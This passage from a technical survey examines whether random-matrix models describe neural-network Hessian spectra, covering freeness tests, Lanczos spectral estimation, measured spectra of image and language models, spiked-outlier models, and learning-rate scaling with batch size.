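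Freeness would follow if H1 were a GOE matrix independent of H0, but it is neither GOE nor independent of H0, so Pennington and Bahri tested freeness directly on a trained network. They trained a rectified autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with 20 hidden units and no biases on 150 CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 4 × 4 grey pixels. This gives 640 weights, 2,400 example–output pairs and a φ of about 0.27. They then compared the eigenvalue histograms of H0 + H1 and H0 + QH1Qᵀ, where Q is a random rotation, and found that they differed only slightly.

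The random rotation Q makes the two matrices free in the limit, even if H0 and H1 depend on each other. Collins and Hayase (2021) state a theorem that gives this result for any Q independent of both H0 and H1, in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*. The second histogram therefore approximates the free sum of the two measured spectra, and neither spectrum needs to have a classical shape.

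A close match shows that the actual orientation of the eigenvectors has little effect on the bulk, which supports using free addition. It is weaker evidence that H0 and H1 are free, because H1 is small if the network fits its data well, and the match may be close for that reason alone. Each eigenvalue of the sum differs from the corresponding eigenvalue of H0 by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of H1, whatever the orientation of H1's eigenvectors.

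At a critical point, part of the match is guaranteed. The average squared eigenvalue of H0 + H1 is tr(H0²) + 2tr(H0H1) + tr(H1²), and only the middle term depends on the orientation. The diagonal of H1 is zero in a rectified network, so after a random rotation the middle term averages zero. Before the rotation, differentiating the network gives

tr(H0H1) = (2/Pm) Σᵢ hᵢᵀ G xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples, xᵢ is an input, hᵢ is its vector of hidden activations, and G is the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights, arranged as a matrix. At a critical point G is zero, and so is tr(H0H1). The two histograms then have the same mean and, averaged over rotations, the same variance, whether or not the matrices are free. Only the third and higher moments can reveal a difference.

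The test also cannot detect alignment between a few eigenvectors. Suppose five eigenvectors of H1 line up with the steepest directions of H0, and we swap them with five others. This changes H1 by a matrix of rank at most 10. A change of rank r moves the fraction of eigenvalues below any given value by at most r/P, which here is 10/640, or 1.6%. A shift this small is easy to miss in a histogram, but it could account for the whole index at a low-loss critical point, since an index of 0.015 is only about ten negative eigenvalues out of 640.

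Even one aligned eigenvector can change whether a critical point is a minimum. If H1 has an eigenvalue of −1 in a direction where H0 has curvature 2, the total curvature there is 1 and the loss curves upward. But if the mean eigenvalue of H0 is 0.5, randomly rotating that eigenvector gives a direction with total curvature of about −0.5. Free addition would then predict a downward direction that the real network does not have. The 3/2 law concerns these few eigenvalues around zero.

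Chen and colleagues recommend comparing densities as the practical way to check freeness, because there are infinitely many mixed traces and the higher-order ones are noisy. Their procedure for numerical samples also finds the first moment at which the real sum and the free sum differ by more than sampling error, then tests each product of that order to find the source of the difference. For H0 and H1, a natural first test is whether tr(H0H1²) equals tr(H0)tr(H1²), as freeness requires. A larger value would mean that H1 acts most strongly in the directions where H0 is large.

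Their procedure also calculates the spectrum expected under ordinary independence. This would be a useful control for the 2017 test. If that spectrum matched the real histogram as well as the rotated one did, the histogram would not be evidence for freeness in particular.

### Freeness theorems for random networks

Mathematicians have proved freeness for some matrices in randomly initialised networks. The derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs is a product D_L W_L … D₁ W₁, where W_ℓ contains the weights of layer ℓ and the diagonal matrix D_ℓ contains the slopes of its activation functions. Earlier calculations of this product's singular values assumed that the weights and slopes were free. Pastur and Slavin point out that the available theorems required the diagonal matrices to be independent of the weights, whereas D_ℓ is a function of W_ℓ. Pastur filled this gap for normal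 weights by showing that one can replace the inputs to the slope functions with independent normal variables.

Collins and Hayase proved freeness for weights that are random orthogonal matrices. If we apply a rotation that leaves the activation vector entering a layer unchanged before we apply the layer's weights, the layer's output and slopes stay the same, and the new weight matrix has the same distribution as the old one. We can therefore randomise the weights in every direction except that of the activation vector without affecting the slopes. With N units, the dependence between weights and slopes is confined to one direction out of N, and it disappears as N grows.

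This result gives the spectrum of H0 for only one example. The full H0 sums over m examples, so the argument would need a rotation that leaves all m activation vectors unchanged. In the Wishart-plus-Wigner model, φ = 2n/m, so φ is below 1 when there are more than twice as many examples as hidden units. The activation vectors will then usually span the whole space, which leaves no direction to randomise. H0 and H1 may still be free at initialisation, but this proof cannot show it.

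Yang (2020) extended the freeness result for weights and slopes to any architecture built from matrix multiplications and functions applied to each coordinate in *Tensor Programs III*. The theorem requires random weights, and Yang explicitly makes no claim about trained ones. Yang also distinguishes derivatives with respect to the inputs from derivatives with respect to the weights, which make up H0.

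Training undermines the reasoning behind these theorems, because each step of gradient descent adds a sum of products of activations and backpropagated errors to a weight matrix, making the weights depend on the activations in many directions. Fan and Wang followed JᵀJ through training in two small simulations, one with a single neuron as the target and the other with two classes of CIFAR-10 images. In both, the bulk of the spectrum stretched, and isolated eigenvalues emerged with eigenvectors that were highly predictive of the training labels.

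## Do measured Hessian spectra have the predicted shape?

The Wishart-plus-Wigner model predicts the wrong spectrum, although a model can predict the right one even when its assumptions about individual entries are false. In trained image classifiers, the eigenvalues of H0 do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and those of H1 do not follow the semicircle law. In a language model, the eigenvalues of H0 span about six orders of magnitude, whereas under the Marchenko–Pastur law the largest would be less than three times the smallest nonzero one.

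### Estimating a spectrum without storing the matrix

Software cannot store the Hessian of a large network, but it can multiply the matrix by any vector v, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute this product exactly. A simpler approximation takes the gradient at two nearby points, a small step h to either side:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + hv) − ∇L(w − hv)] / 2h.

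The Lanczos method, published in 1950, turns these products into an estimate of the spectrum. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, applied it to networks with tens of millions of weights. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random unit vector v.
2. Multiply by H, remove from the result its components along all the earlier vectors, and rescale it to unit length. Repeat until there are m perpendicular vectors.
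3. Write H in terms of these vectors. This gives an m × m matrix T whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and directly beside it.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of T, and give each one a weight equal to the squared first entry of its eigenvector.

The m weighted points approximate the spectral density. Their k-th moment equals vᵀHᵏv for every k up to 2m − 1, and the average of vᵀHᵏv over random v is tr(Hᵏ), the k-th moment of the full spectrum. The estimate is a single point near the mean eigenvalue when m = 1, and two points that match the first three moments when m = 2. One starting vector v is often enough for a large network, because the random fluctuations shrink as the number of parameters grows.

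Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough that they could compute every eigenvalue. They used m = 90 and ten starting vectors, and replaced each point with a narrow normal curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012; it would be 2 if the curves did not overlap.

The method has trouble resolving eigenvalues close to zero. By a rule of thumb in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the smallest eigenvalue it can resolve after m steps is the largest eigenvalue divided by m². That limit is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue after 10 steps, about 1/8,000 after 90 and less than a millionth after 1,200. Smaller eigenvalues merge into the peak at zero, so a plot cannot show whether they are exactly zero or only very small.

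The method accurately estimates the positions of the largest eigenvalues but not their number. One eigenvalue among 28 million should have a weight of 1/28,000,000, but its actual weight is the squared overlap between its eigenvector and the random starting vector, which varies widely between draws. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) therefore computed the top eigenvalues separately and removed them before estimating the rest.

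Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors lose their orthogonality, and the output then contains "ghosts", repeated copies of an eigenvalue that occurs only once. Preventing this requires storing all m vectors, each with as many entries as the network has weights. Ghorbani and colleagues stored 90 vectors, whereas Papyan kept only three at a time and accepted the ghosts. Meterez and colleagues stored 1,200 vectors for a model with 168 million weights, which took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 processors.

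### A peak at zero, a bulk and a few outliers

The first measurements used networks small enough for exact calculation. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits. A network with 10 hidden units had 7,960 weights. After training, a very large share of the eigenvalues were at or near zero, and adding hidden units produced more such eigenvalues.

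In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) found that a few outlier eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and that their number roughly matched the number of classes. According to Papyan, the early experiments covered networks with up to 70 hidden units per layer, trained on MNIST or on synthetic clusters of points. These experiments suggested that the architecture shapes the bulk of the spectrum and the data determine the outliers.

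Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights, trained on several standard image sets. There were again about as many outliers as classes. The outliers appeared in H0 at nearly the same positions as in the full Hessian, and in 2019 work on their structure, Papyan traced them to differences between classes. Most of the bulk came from H1.

Ghorbani and colleagues followed the Hessian spectrum of a residual network with 460,000 weights as it trained on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, leaving at most 46 that were not. In a version of the network without batch normalization (a standard rescaling of each layer's activations), the near-zero eigenvalues together still accounted for almost half of the summed absolute eigenvalues.

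The outliers were also much larger relative to the rest of the spectrum in networks without batch normalization. The number of classes therefore gives a rough idea of how many outliers to expect, but not how far they will lie from the bulk.

Sagun and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues left after training were far smaller in magnitude than the positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a much larger image set. On ImageNet, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues added up to nearly as much as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449 in the paper's units). Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the earlier result came from datasets small enough for a network to fit perfectly. This explanation is consistent with the role of H1, which supplies the negative curvature and stays large as long as the errors do.

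Arjevani reproduces the pattern in very small networks and finds further clusters of eigenvalues between the peak and the outliers. The pattern also appears in regression, where there are no classes. In Arjevani's example, the number of outliers grows with the number of inputs.

### H0 and H1 against the classical laws

Granziol compared these spectra directly with the random-matrix predictions, using two networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. VGG-16 is a 16-layer convolutional network with about 15.3 million weights, and PreResNet-110 is a 110-layer residual network. The spectrum of each full Hessian had a large peak at zero, a lopsided bulk and outliers, whereas a semicircle is symmetric and has no such peak or outliers.

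For VGG-16, Granziol also estimated H0 and H1 separately at several stages of training. With 50,000 examples and 100 outputs, there are 5 million example–output pairs, so φ is about 3.1. If H0 were a Wishart matrix, about two thirds of its eigenvalues would be exactly zero. The rest would lie between 0.56 and 7.6 times the mean eigenvalue, with a gap between them and zero.

The measured H0 has no such gap. Most of its nonzero eigenvalues are close to zero, and the density falls quickly from there. A coarse Lanczos estimate is unlikely to have hidden a gap, because in exact arithmetic at most one of the m points from each starting vector can fall inside a gap. Papyan's plots show that too few steps can create a false one. Changing the scale of the Wishart matrix does not remove the mismatch. A small enough scale would bring all the eigenvalues close to zero, but the law would then not match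 the rest of the bulk.

On a logarithmic scale, the measured density of H1 has a narrow peak at zero and falls steeply on both sides. It does not follow the semicircle, which on that scale is almost flat and then drops sharply at its edges. Granziol also found outliers in H1, smaller than those in H0, though Papyan had found none in the H1 of VGG11.

Papyan measured the tails of H1 in a VGG11 network trained on MNIST and evaluated on test images. The spectrum was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, and over part of its range the density fell roughly as |λ|^(−2.7). A second estimate, from the logarithms of the eigenvalues, gave |λ|^(−2.2). The two fits disagree, so the exponent is uncertain. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is also only weak evidence for an exact power law. A semicircle has no tail, so it is incompatible with either exponent.

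These results also weaken the theoretical case for the 3/2 law. Pennington and Bahri derived the exponent from a density that rises as a square root from an edge near zero, but in these networks the density peaks sharply around zero. Granziol points out that free addition of the two classical laws would not produce this peak. The 3/2 law may still hold in the small squared-loss networks where Pennington and Bahri observed it, but their derivation does not apply to VGG-16.

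Granziol's comparison does not show that dependence between the entries causes the mismatch, because part of the mismatch in H0 could come from unequal variances, which the squared-loss model does not include. These networks use cross-entropy loss, so H0 contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is close to zero for images the network classifies confidently and much larger for images it classifies with low confidence. The examples therefore contribute very unequal amounts to H0. When φ is above 1, even independent random vectors would fill the gap above zero if their lengths were very unequal.

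The same factor changes the relative size of H0 and H1. In the squared-loss model, H1 shrinks with the errors while H0 stays large. In Papyan's VGG11 runs on CIFAR-10, H0 grew early in training, peaked when the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible compared with H1. The formulas make this plausible, because if a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the error in H1 is 0.01 and the factor in H0 is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so both terms shrink together.

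Cross-entropy errors would vanish only if the network's outputs became infinite, so classifying every training image correctly does not remove H1. Granziol trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 0.001, and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue was still −0.004 or lower.

### Finite size does not explain the mismatch

The spectrum of a finite matrix deviates a little from the limiting laws. For matrices with independent entries, the deviation is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as P^(−1/4), so at the size of VGG-16 the fraction of eigenvalues below any given value could be off by about 0.016. The guarantee for Wishart matrices is much weaker when φ is close to 1, but here φ is about 3.

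The measured deviations are much larger than this. Only about 13% of a semicircle's mass lies within a tenth of its radius from zero, while Ghorbani and colleagues found nearly all the eigenvalues of their residual network close to zero. The rate leaves out a constant factor, but a reasonable constant would not explain a difference of more than 80 percentage points. Granziol concludes that the Hessian must have a fundamentally different structure. This conclusion is about the overall density, but the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues could still follow the GOE, as those between nuclear energy levels do.

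If finite size were the cause, the mismatch should also shrink in larger networks. Measurements on language models test this.

### Spectra of language models

The largest models measured so far have the least detailed spectral estimates. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, but ghost eigenvalues limited the method to ten Lanczos steps. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also used ten steps to measure OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, and found very large negative eigenvalues. Ten steps give only ten points, which can show the extremes of a spectrum but not the shape of its bulk.

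Numerical error can also make a Hessian look like a random matrix. Granziol and Juarev varied the step h in the two-gradient approximation on Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights. Steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ gave clear outliers. With a step of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. If h is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference between the gradients, and if it is too large, the Hessian itself changes between the two points. A good fit to a random-matrix law is therefore hard to interpret unless it persists when h changes.

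The amount of data mattered less. The spectrum of Pythia-160M barely changed when Granziol and Juarev increased the sample from 1% to 30% of their data subset. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a smaller Pythia model, with 70 million weights, to bound how well such models generalize. The bound required a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so the paper shifted the whole spectrum upward by the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue.

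Meterez and colleagues made a much more detailed measurement on a smaller model. They trained a transformer with 168 million weights on 3 billion tokens (pieces of text), then estimated its spectra with 1,200 Lanczos steps on 10 million tokens. Repeating the estimate with 100 million tokens gave nearly the same result. They could resolve eigenvalues as small as about a millionth of the largest.

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum had a group of large eigenvalues followed by a long tail, with the break near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The model predicts each token from a vocabulary of 8,192, so this fits the rule that the number of outliers is close to the number of classes. The corresponding eigenvectors lay mostly in the output layer. The break disappeared at a batch size of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to how the Adam optimizer rescales the weights.

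In the tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.96) for H0 and i^(−0.65) for the full Hessian. The exponent did not depend on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling. These power laws imply that eigenvalues shrink by a factor of about 80 for H0 and 20 for the full Hessian between the 100,000th and the ten-millionth. For a semicircle with the same number of eigenvalues, the factor would be only 1.3.

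The Marchenko–Pastur law fits even worse. With 10 million tokens and 8,192 outputs, φ is about 0.002, and the eigenvalues of a Wishart matrix would all lie within a factor of 1.2 of each other. Counting each token as only one example raises φ to about 17, but the nonzero eigenvalues would still lie within a factor of 2.7. This transformer has about eleven times as many weights as VGG-16, and its spectrum is no closer to the classical laws.

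We can compare these powers with Papyan's by converting them into density exponents. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α), the density falls as λ^(−1−1/α), which gives an exponent of about −2.0 for H0 and −2.5 for the Hessian. Papyan's estimates for H1 in an image classifier were −2.2 and −2.7. The similarity is suggestive, but the two studies measured different matrices in very different networks. Granziol and Juarev also cite Tang and colleagues, who reported power-law spectra in both image and language models in 2025.

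### Products of random matrices and sparse matrices

Granziol proposed two replacements for the classical ensembles, both with spectra that peak strongly at zero. The first multiplies several independent random matrices together. A product of many random factors can easily be very small or very large, so the singular values of the matrix product spread over several orders of magnitude. If the matrices have different dimensions, the narrowest one also limits the rank. For example, the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with at least 990 zero eigenvalues.

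For H1, Granziol fitted a density proportional to |λ|^(−2+2/l), cut off at a maximum size, where l is the number of factors. For H0, Granziol simulated matrices of the form XXᵀ, with X a product of five random matrices of various dimensions. Both plots resembled the measured spectra of VGG-16. Granziol called the agreement excellent, but judged it by eye and did not test the fit statistically.

The formula for H1 also has a mathematical problem, because it gives the density of eigenvalues over a disc in the complex plane, while H1 is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues. The formula describes a product of independent square matrices, which is generally not symmetric and so has complex eigenvalues. It cannot be a spectral density on the real line, because with two or more factors it has infinite mass near zero. Its exponent is also never steeper than −2 for any number of factors, while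 Papyan's estimates for H1 are −2.2 and −2.7.

The second proposal starts with a Wigner or Wishart matrix and sets most of its entries to zero at random, leaving about k nonzero entries per row on average. If k is 3 in a large Wigner matrix, about 5% of the rows are empty, and each gives an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The spectrum also extends beyond the edges of the semicircle. Granziol found that sparse matrices looked more like the measured spectra than the classical ensembles did, and that products of sparse matrices looked closer still. But the tail of a sparse Wigner matrix eventually falls roughly as (ek/λ²)^(λ²), much faster than any power law.

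Unlike the product model, the sparse model can be tested directly by looking at individual Hessian entries. Granziol sampled rows from the Hessian of VGG-16 and found that only about 8% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, the limit of numerical precision. Each row therefore has around 14 million entries distinguishable from zero. About 84% were smaller than 10⁻⁶, so most entries are small, but the matrix is not sparse in the sense the model requires. Granziol therefore treats sparsity as relevant but not sufficient to explain the spectrum.

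Granziol also notes, as support, that a large peak at zero would help explain why curves of low loss can connect separate minima. But this would support any ensemble with many eigenvalues near zero. Matrix products and sparse matrices are very different, yet both have spectra that resemble the same plots, so we cannot tell from the resemblance which, if either, describes the Hessian. The number of factors and the degree of sparsity are also adjustable. For instance, Granziol's simulations use five factors, although VGG-16 has 16 layers.

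A derivation would fix these choices in advance. Pennington and Bahri's refined model of H1, for example, has exactly two factors, and φ determines how heavy its tails are, so a measurement can contradict it. Granziol's ensembles are not derived from the network, and their parameters are not functions of the loss, so even a perfect fit to one spectrum would not predict how the index changes from one critical point to another.

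## Why does free addition miss the outliers, and can they be put back?

Ten outliers among ten million eigenvalues make up one millionth of the spectral density. If their number stays at ten while the matrix grows, that share tends to zero. Free addition uses only limiting densities, so it misses them. Theorists put the outliers back by adding a fixed matrix of small rank to the random one, and a simple formula gives the outliers' positions. But the theorist has to supply the added matrix's rank and nonzero eigenvalues, and adding it doesn't change the shape of the bulk.

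Outliers can matter even when they are a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues. Suppose the bulk is a semicircle between −2 and 2, and ten of the ten million eigenvalues equal 10. The average squared eigenvalue rises only from 1 to 1.0001, but the average tenth power rises from 42 to about 10,000. The Lanczos method finds the largest eigenvalues quickly because it matches such averages, which are called moments.

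### One spike on a random matrix

The spiked model is X + θuuᵀ, where X is a large random matrix with a known bulk, u is a unit vector and θ is a number. The added matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, θ, called the spike. If X is a Wigner matrix whose semicircle has radius 2, a spike of 3 produces an outlier at 3.33, but a spike of 0.8 produces none and leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2. In this case, an outlier appears only when the spike exceeds 1. This threshold is called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it for matrices of Wishart type. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) extended it to a wide class of bulks in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*.

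Suppose z lies outside the spectrum of X and is an eigenvalue of X + θuuᵀ, with eigenvector v. Then

(zI − X)v = θ(uᵀv)u.

Multiplying both sides by uᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹ and cancelling uᵀv leaves 1 = θ·uᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹u. In coordinates where X is diagonal, with eigenvalues λₖ, this becomes

Σₖ uₖ²/(z − λₖ) = 1/θ.

So far everything is exact. If u points in a generic direction relative to the eigenvectors of X, each uₖ² is about 1/N, and the sum is close to G(z), the Stieltjes transform of the bulk. The outlier therefore sits where G(z) = 1/θ. The R transform satisfies G(R(s) + 1/s) = s, so setting s = 1/θ gives

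z = θ + R(1/θ).

For a semicircle, R(s) = σ²s, so the outlier is at θ + σ²/θ, which is 3⅓ when σ = 1 and θ = 3.

The value of G at the edge of the bulk sets the threshold for an outlier. To the right of the bulk, G falls steadily from this value to zero, so G(z) = 1/θ has a solution there only if 1/θ is smaller than G at the edge. For the semicircle of radius 2, G equals 1 at the edge, so a spike of 0.8, which would need G(z) = 1.25, produces no outlier. The formula θ + 1/θ still gives 2.05 for this spike, which is the outlier position for a spike of 1.25, so the condition θ > 1 has to be checked separately.

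A threshold exists only if G stays finite at the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that this holds when the density falls to zero there as any positive power of the distance to the edge, which includes the square-root edges of the classical laws. The arcsine density becomes infinite at its edges, and so does G, so every positive spike θ produces an outlier at √(θ² + 4). For example, a spike of 0.8 produces one at 2.15.

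Free addition loses the R transform of the spike, which Granziol calculates for a single spike as approximately (1/N)·θ/(1 − θs). As N grows, this term tends to zero for every s except 1/θ, where the denominator is zero. Free addition sets s = G(z), so the lost term matters only at the z where G(z) = 1/θ, which is the position of the outlier.

The first equation above also gives the outlier's eigenvector v, which is proportional to (zI − X)⁻¹u. Its squared overlap with the spike, (uᵀv)², tends to 1 − R′(1/θ)/θ², where R′ is the derivative of R. For the semicircle this is 1 − σ²/θ².

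| Spike θ (σ = 1) | Outlier | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.167 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.333 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.99 |

An outlier just beyond the edge is thus a poor guide to the direction that caused it, because most of its eigenvector is noise.

### Spikes on the Wishart-plus-Wigner bulk

The R transform of Pennington and Bahri's simple model is 1/(1 − φs) + 2εs. At φ = ½ and ε = 0.01, a spike of 5 gives

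z = 5 + 1/(1 − 0.1) + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 6.115.

The bulk ends at about 2.93, and a spike has to exceed about 1.21 to separate from it. The spike at 5 moves to 6.115, mostly because the bulk has a mean of 1, which raises the curvature in every direction by 1 on average. The bulk's variance, φ + 2ε = 0.52, adds about 0.52/5 ≈ 0.10, and the higher free cumulants add the remaining 0.01.

Nearly all of this shift comes from the Wishart part. The spike and the Wishart matrix alone give an outlier at 6.111, and the Wigner part moves it by only 0.004. So if we count the spike as part of H0, the outliers of H0 and of the full Hessian should almost coincide at low loss. Papyan saw this in VGG11, though any model with a small H1 would predict it.

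A negative spike can turn a minimum into a saddle. At energy 0.01, which is below the threshold for φ = ½, the model without spikes predicts a minimum. Adding a spike of −1 puts an eigenvalue at −1 + 1/1.5 − 0.02 ≈ −0.35, so the critical point is a saddle.

### What the repair costs

The theorist chooses the spikes, and for any measured outlier z, a spike of θ = 1/G(z) reproduces its position exactly. Matching the positions of ten outliers with ten spikes therefore doesn't test the model. The model can be tested only if it also predicts something else, such as the overlap of eigenvectors or how an outlier moves when the noise changes. Fitting the spikes also doesn't explain where they come from in a real network.

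The formula also fails if the spike lines up with eigenvectors of the bulk. In the earlier example, with a semicircle of radius 2 and a spike of 3, the outlier is at 5 instead of 3.33 if u is the top eigenvector of X. If u is the bottom eigenvector, the spike moves an eigenvalue from −2 to 1, which is inside the bulk, so there is no outlier. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi exclude such cases by requiring X and the spike matrix to be independent and one of them to have a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. It isn't clear that a Hessian satisfies anything similar, since the large and small eigenvalues of H0 come from the same matrix of derivatives.

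Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) replace rotation invariance with a weaker condition in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*. They assume that the eigenvectors of the random part have no statistically preferred directions, so their components along any fixed direction behave like normal variables of equal variance. Mathematicians have proved this for general Wigner matrices, but it remains an assumption for the noise in a network's Hessian.

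Their paper also points out a trap. If the fixed matrix A has a bulk of its own as well as a few large eigenvalues, an eigenvalue θ of A moves to

θ + R(G_A(θ)),

where R belongs to the random part alone and G_A is the Stieltjes transform of A's bulk. This reduces to θ + R(1/θ) only if nearly all of A's eigenvalues are zero. The difference can be large. Suppose that 5 is an eigenvalue of H0 itself, and treat H0 as fixed. Adding the Wigner part then moves it to 5.005, whereas putting 5 into the earlier calculation gives 6.115, because that calculation mixes the spike with the Wishart bulk a second time.

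Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko (2026) prove in *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices* that the same rule holds for a Wigner matrix even when the number of spikes grows with the matrix, as long as the spikes' share of the eigenvalues tends to zero. They had weight matrices in mind rather than Hessians, but the result would suit a network whose Hessian has more outliers as the network gets larger.

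Putting the outliers back does not improve the fit to the bulk. A hundred spikes in the Hessian of VGG-16 change the fraction of eigenvalues below any value by at most seven millionths, far less than the discrepancies from the missing gap in H0 and the sharp peak in H1. The bulk's wrong shape has little effect on the predicted positions of large outliers. For a large spike θ, the formula gives roughly θ plus the bulk's mean plus its variance divided by θ, so any bulk with the same mean and variance gives nearly the same answer. Near the edge of the bulk, the shape matters a great deal, and a bulk with a long tail may have no clear edge for an outlier to cross.

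### Batch size and learning rate

The most practical use of a spiked Hessian is in setting the learning rate, the number by which gradient descent multiplies the gradient at each step. In a direction with curvature λ, a step overshoots and raises the loss if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, so the largest eigenvalue limits the rate. Training normally computes the gradient on a random batch of B of the m training examples, so the relevant curvature is that of the batch.

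Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, model the batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus sampling noise. They take the full Hessian to be of low rank, so its large eigenvalues act as the spikes, and the noise to follow a semicircle. Their conditions let the noise entries depend on one another, provided the dependence is weak and the variances are even enough across rows. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, that of the batch Hessian is

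λ′ = λ + s²/λ if λ > s, and 2s otherwise, where s² = Pσ²(1/B − 1/m).

Here P is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of a Hessian entry across examples. Smaller batches are noisier, so their Hessians have a larger top eigenvalue.

The formula was tested on VGG-16 with 45,000 CIFAR-100 training images. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on batches of 128 was well above that of the full Hessian. The prediction was within one standard deviation of the measured value, but the standard deviation was large. A version for H0 with Wishart noise, where the shift is again R(1/θ), fitted better. That isn't surprising, because the noise in H0 cannot follow a semicircle here. With 100 outputs, the full H0 has rank at most 4.5 million and the batch H0 at most 12,800, so at least 70% of the eigenvalues of their difference are zero.

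Granziol and colleagues use the formula to argue that the largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent should grow in proportion to the batch size B until the noise no longer matters, and then level off. To test this, they found the largest rate at which VGG-16 would train with batches of 128, then scaled the rate in proportion to B. Accuracy stayed steady for batches up to 512, fell slightly at 1,024 and further at 2,048, and training failed at 4,096. A wide residual network showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 and on small ImageNet images. When they scaled the rate with the square root of B, some runs trained poorly or diverged.

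Linear scaling therefore works over a useful range, but it does not follow from the semicircle formula. The argument for it requires s²/λ to be much larger than λ, while the formula applies only when λ > s, which makes s²/λ smaller than λ. As long as an outlier exists, λ′ cannot exceed 2λ. Once the noise is large enough to eliminate the outlier, λ′ is 2s, which falls only in proportion to 1/√B. So for batches much smaller than the data set, the formula predicts that the stable rate grows no faster than √B if the full Hessian stays the same. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 should at most double the stable rate. In the experiment it more than doubled, since 0.02 was already too high at 128 and 0.04 still worked at 512.

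Wishart noise could restore the linear rule, because the upper edge of a Wishart bulk is roughly proportional to 1/B when P is much larger than B. This explanation requires the largest eigenvalue to belong to the noise, but Granziol and colleagues observed separate outliers in all their experiments. Earlier work had also derived linear scaling from gradient noise without using the Hessian, so the experiments do not single out the spiked model.

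Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which serves as a rough estimate of curvature. If that curvature estimate is accurate for the outlier directions but poor for the many directions at the edge of the bulk, the edge limits the learning rate. The edge scales as 1/√B, so the learning rate should grow as √B. With this scaling, VGG-16 trained consistently for batches as small as 16, with slight instability at 8. With linear scaling, training diverged as soon as the batch size doubled, and shrinking the batch raised the test error from about 38% to 43%. These results support the square-root rule, but the explanation depends on how inaccurate the curvature estimate is at the edge, which nobody measured directly.

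As a stricter test of the model, Baskerville and colleagues examined how the outliers change with the batch size B. They fitted one formula, derived from their general rule, to the five largest eigenvalues of three networks. The fit was excellent for all three before training. For a wide residual network, it worsened early in training but recovered by the end. For VGG-16, it failed almost completely at the end of training, and for a small fully connected network it was already poor after one pass through the data.

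In the fitted formula, the noise scale could fall as any power of B, and the best-fitting power was generally not ½. But if the examples are independent draws, the standard deviation of every entry falls as exactly B^(−1/2). A different power suggests that the noise spectrum changes shape with B, whereas the model assumes that only its width changes.

### Do outliers destroy the layered structure?

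Outliers also matter for the spin-glass theorems, in which the lowest critical points form layers with zero, one, two and more negative eigenvalues. Granziol argues that outliers invalidate both this structure and the claim that all high-loss critical points are saddles of high index. Granziol is right that the proofs use precise estimates for the extreme eigenvalues of a GOE matrix, and that these eigenvalues follow a different law in a matrix with outliers. But the conclusions may still hold, because linear algebra limits how much a few outliers can change the number of negative eigenvalues.

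Let G be any symmetric matrix and S a symmetric matrix of rank r, and number the eigenvalues from the smallest up. Weyl's interlacing inequalities state that

λₖ₋ᵣ(G) ≤ λₖ(G + S) ≤ λₖ₊ᵣ(G).

Adding S therefore shifts the eigenvalues by at most r places in sorted order and changes the number of negative eigenvalues by at most r. This holds however large S is and however it depends on G. If all the nonzero eigenvalues of S are positive, the number of negative eigenvalues cannot rise.

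At high-loss critical points of the 3-spin glass, with an energy of −1.5 per variable, about 1.4% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. With a million variables that is 14,000, and adding a hundred outliers would still leave at least 13,900 negative.

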